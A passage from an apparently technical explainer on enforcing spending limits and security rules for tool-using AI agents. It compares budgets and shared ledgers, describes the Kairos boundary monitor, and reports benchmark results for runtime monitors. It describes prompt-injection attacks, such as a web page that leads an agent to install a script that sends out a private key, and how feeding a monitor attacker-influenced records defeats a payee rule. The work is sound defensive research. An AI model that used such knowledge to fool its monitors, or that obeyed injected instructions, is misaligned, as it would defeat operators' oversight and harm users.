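Each service sees only its own amount. If each one applies the 100-euro limit to its own calls, all three can approve 100 euros each, and Ana can lose 300. Each service has followed its instructions and has no sign that anything is wrong.

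The sound rule for a partial view, by contrast, is too strict. When service 1 receives the first payment of the day, it cannot rule out that service 2 has already paid out 100 euros. Service 1 would have to refuse, and so would the other services, so Ana's agents could never pay anyone.

Ana can restore the limit by dividing it in advance. She issues three capabilities with budgets *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃* that add up to 100, such as 40, 30 and 30. Each service checks only its own total:

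x₁ ≤ b₁, x₂ ≤ b₂ and x₃ ≤ b₃ ⇒ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 100

Dividing the 100 euros among the services reduces flexibility. A 50-euro bill at service 1 now fails even if nobody has spent anything that day, because 60 euros are reserved for the other two services.

| Arrangement | Most that Ana can lose in a day | A 50-euro bill at service 1, with nothing spent | Contact needed when paying |
|---|---|---|---|
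| A 100-euro limit at each service | 300 euros | Paid | None |
| Each service refuses anything that might break the limit | Nothing | Refused | None |
| Budgets of 40, 30 and 30 euros | 100 euros | Refused | None |
| One shared ledger | 100 euros | Paid | The ledger |

A shared ledger enforces Ana's original rule exactly if it checks the total and records the new payment in a single step. Otherwise, if Ana's agents have spent 60 euros, two services could both read that figure, each approve a 40-euro payment, and bring the total to 140 euros. Every payment also depends on reaching the ledger, so when the network fails, a service must either refuse the payment or risk wrongly approving it, as with revocation.

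The two methods can be combined. The ledger could release the limit in 10-euro portions, and each service could request as many as a payment needs. Each service would then hold less than 10 euros unused, and a service that lost its connection could still spend what it had left. Ana could also move money between fixed budgets. If she moves some from service 2 to service 1, service 2 has to confirm that its budget has fallen before service 1's rises, or the budgets will total more than 100 euros for a time.

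Splitting the limit still requires a complete view, but only when Ana issues the capabilities, because someone has to add up all three budgets. If her assistant and her accounting program each issued 100 euros' worth on her behalf, the effective limit would be 200. The services must also agree on when the day ends and count their own payments honestly.

### Which rules need a shared history

Schneider observed that if all the events a rule depends on happen at one component, that component can enforce the rule with little communication and without relying on any other component. If several monitors each enforce their own rule, together they enforce all the rules. Much of Ana's job can be divided this way.

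| Rule | What the check depends on | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| B may read only the contract | The current request | The document store |
| No payment exceeds 40 euros | The current request | The payment service |
| B receives only one payment for the job | Earlier payments at the same service | The payment service |
| No payment before the translation is in the store | An event at the store | The payment service, with a signed receipt from the store |
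| At most 100 euros a day across three services | Payments at all three | A shared ledger, or each service with its own budget |
| No outside mail after a read of the contract | Reads at the store and mail elsewhere | A monitor that sees both |

The receipt in the fourth row works because the rule requires something to have happened, and B wants the money, so it has a reason to make sure the payment service gets the receipt. A receipt can't establish that something hasn't happened, as the rule in the last row requires. If the mail service has no record of a read, either the assistant hasn't read the contract or nobody has passed the record on. To enforce the rule, the mail service would have to query the store, or the store would have to notify the mail service before releasing the text.

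Ana can therefore avoid much of the need for a shared history by writing rules that one resource can check by itself, such as limits on single requests, budgets for each service and conditions that a receipt can satisfy. Prohibitions that depend on events elsewhere still need that history.

### Kairos and the system boundary

On a single machine, an operator can see more of a run by moving the monitor outside the agent's environment. Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues described in October 2026, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and puts the monitor on the host computer. The agent can affect the outside world only through its working directory, the network and the terminal where the user gives it tasks. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

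Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees that hold whatever the agent does:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

These guarantees assume that the machine has no other channels to the outside, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model's supplier isn't helping the attacker. They don't cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine.

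Kairos can also hold actions back, as an edit automaton does. It writes file changes to a separate copy that only the agent sees, and it can delay an outgoing request while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. In one example, a web page leads an agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of a project. Installing such a script is often legitimate, so Kairos holds the change. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the request and discards the script.

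If the agent needs the real reply, as it does when it fetches a page, Kairos has to decide at once, which puts it in the same position as Ray's gate.

The operator's policy releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient of a message, come from trusted sources and its data is allowed to go to that destination. The policy can also forbid effects outright, and it defers the remaining decisions to a second model or a person. Hempel and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks, using a second model for the deferred decisions. They ran each arrangement once, with nobody available to approve blocked actions.

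| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, strict mode | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Strict mode refuses everything that the policy can't approve by itself. It completed half as many ordinary tasks and did not stop measurably more attacks. But strict mode turns off both the delays and the second model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in completed tasks came from waiting for more evidence.

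The attack figures also don't test complete mediation, so the case for it rests on the design and its assumptions. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. They measured only the speed of the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request.

Monitoring at the system boundary has a disadvantage too, because Kairos sees only a request to an address with some data in it, whereas a tool gateway sees a call named "send money" with a labelled payee. Kairos can therefore express fewer rules and has to leave more decisions to the second model.

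Holding actions back makes agents less useful on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos let 1.7% of attacks succeed, compared with a published figure of 37.8% for an undefended agent. But it completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

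If operator A ran Ana's assistant in Kairos, the monitor would see every request the assistant sent to B, but nothing B did afterwards.

### Rules that depend on history, tested on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much a run's history helps a monitor. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against rules about time and data. STAC is a set of 483 attacks that each combine harmless-looking calls with a harmful last step.

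Five general rules each required prior approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. Other rules checked where a value came from. In the banking tasks, one flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's records. The AgentDojo figures below are for runs with GPT-4o, and the only attacks included are those that had succeeded.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
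|---|---|---|
| All five general rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| All five general rules, STAC | 71.8% | STAC has no benign runs |
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: e-mail to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The general rules refer to past events, but on these records they worked almost like checks on single calls. In AgentDojo, the user states a task once and sends no further messages, so no run contains an approval. The rule therefore can't distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one an attacker wanted, and it flags both. The projection argument predicts this over-blocking when a monitor can't distinguish two histories.

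The payee rule uses information that the records do contain, and it reduced false alarms by more than it reduced detection. The false-alarm rate fell from 44% to 24%, but there were only 25 benign banking runs, so this is a change from 11 runs to six. In a larger pool of 700 benign runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule also flags. The rise in the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, from 1.8 to 2.9, is better evidence for the rule.

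In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the general rules fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. This doesn't show that a live monitor would have prevented those attacks, because Kekatos and colleagues never ran an agent, and Ray's results show that an agent may do something different after a refusal.

A monitor could enforce better rules if the records were more complete. None of the attack records includes real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Approvals are easier to find in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to the agent throughout. There, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an explicit approval before the agent changed anything.

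The record also has to be trustworthy. When Kekatos and colleagues let an attacker influence what the monitor read, the simple payee rule no longer flagged 94% of the banking runs it had flagged before. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent itself had made, and the same attack changed none of the verdicts. Without an attacker, the two versions had the same detection and false-alarm rates, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.
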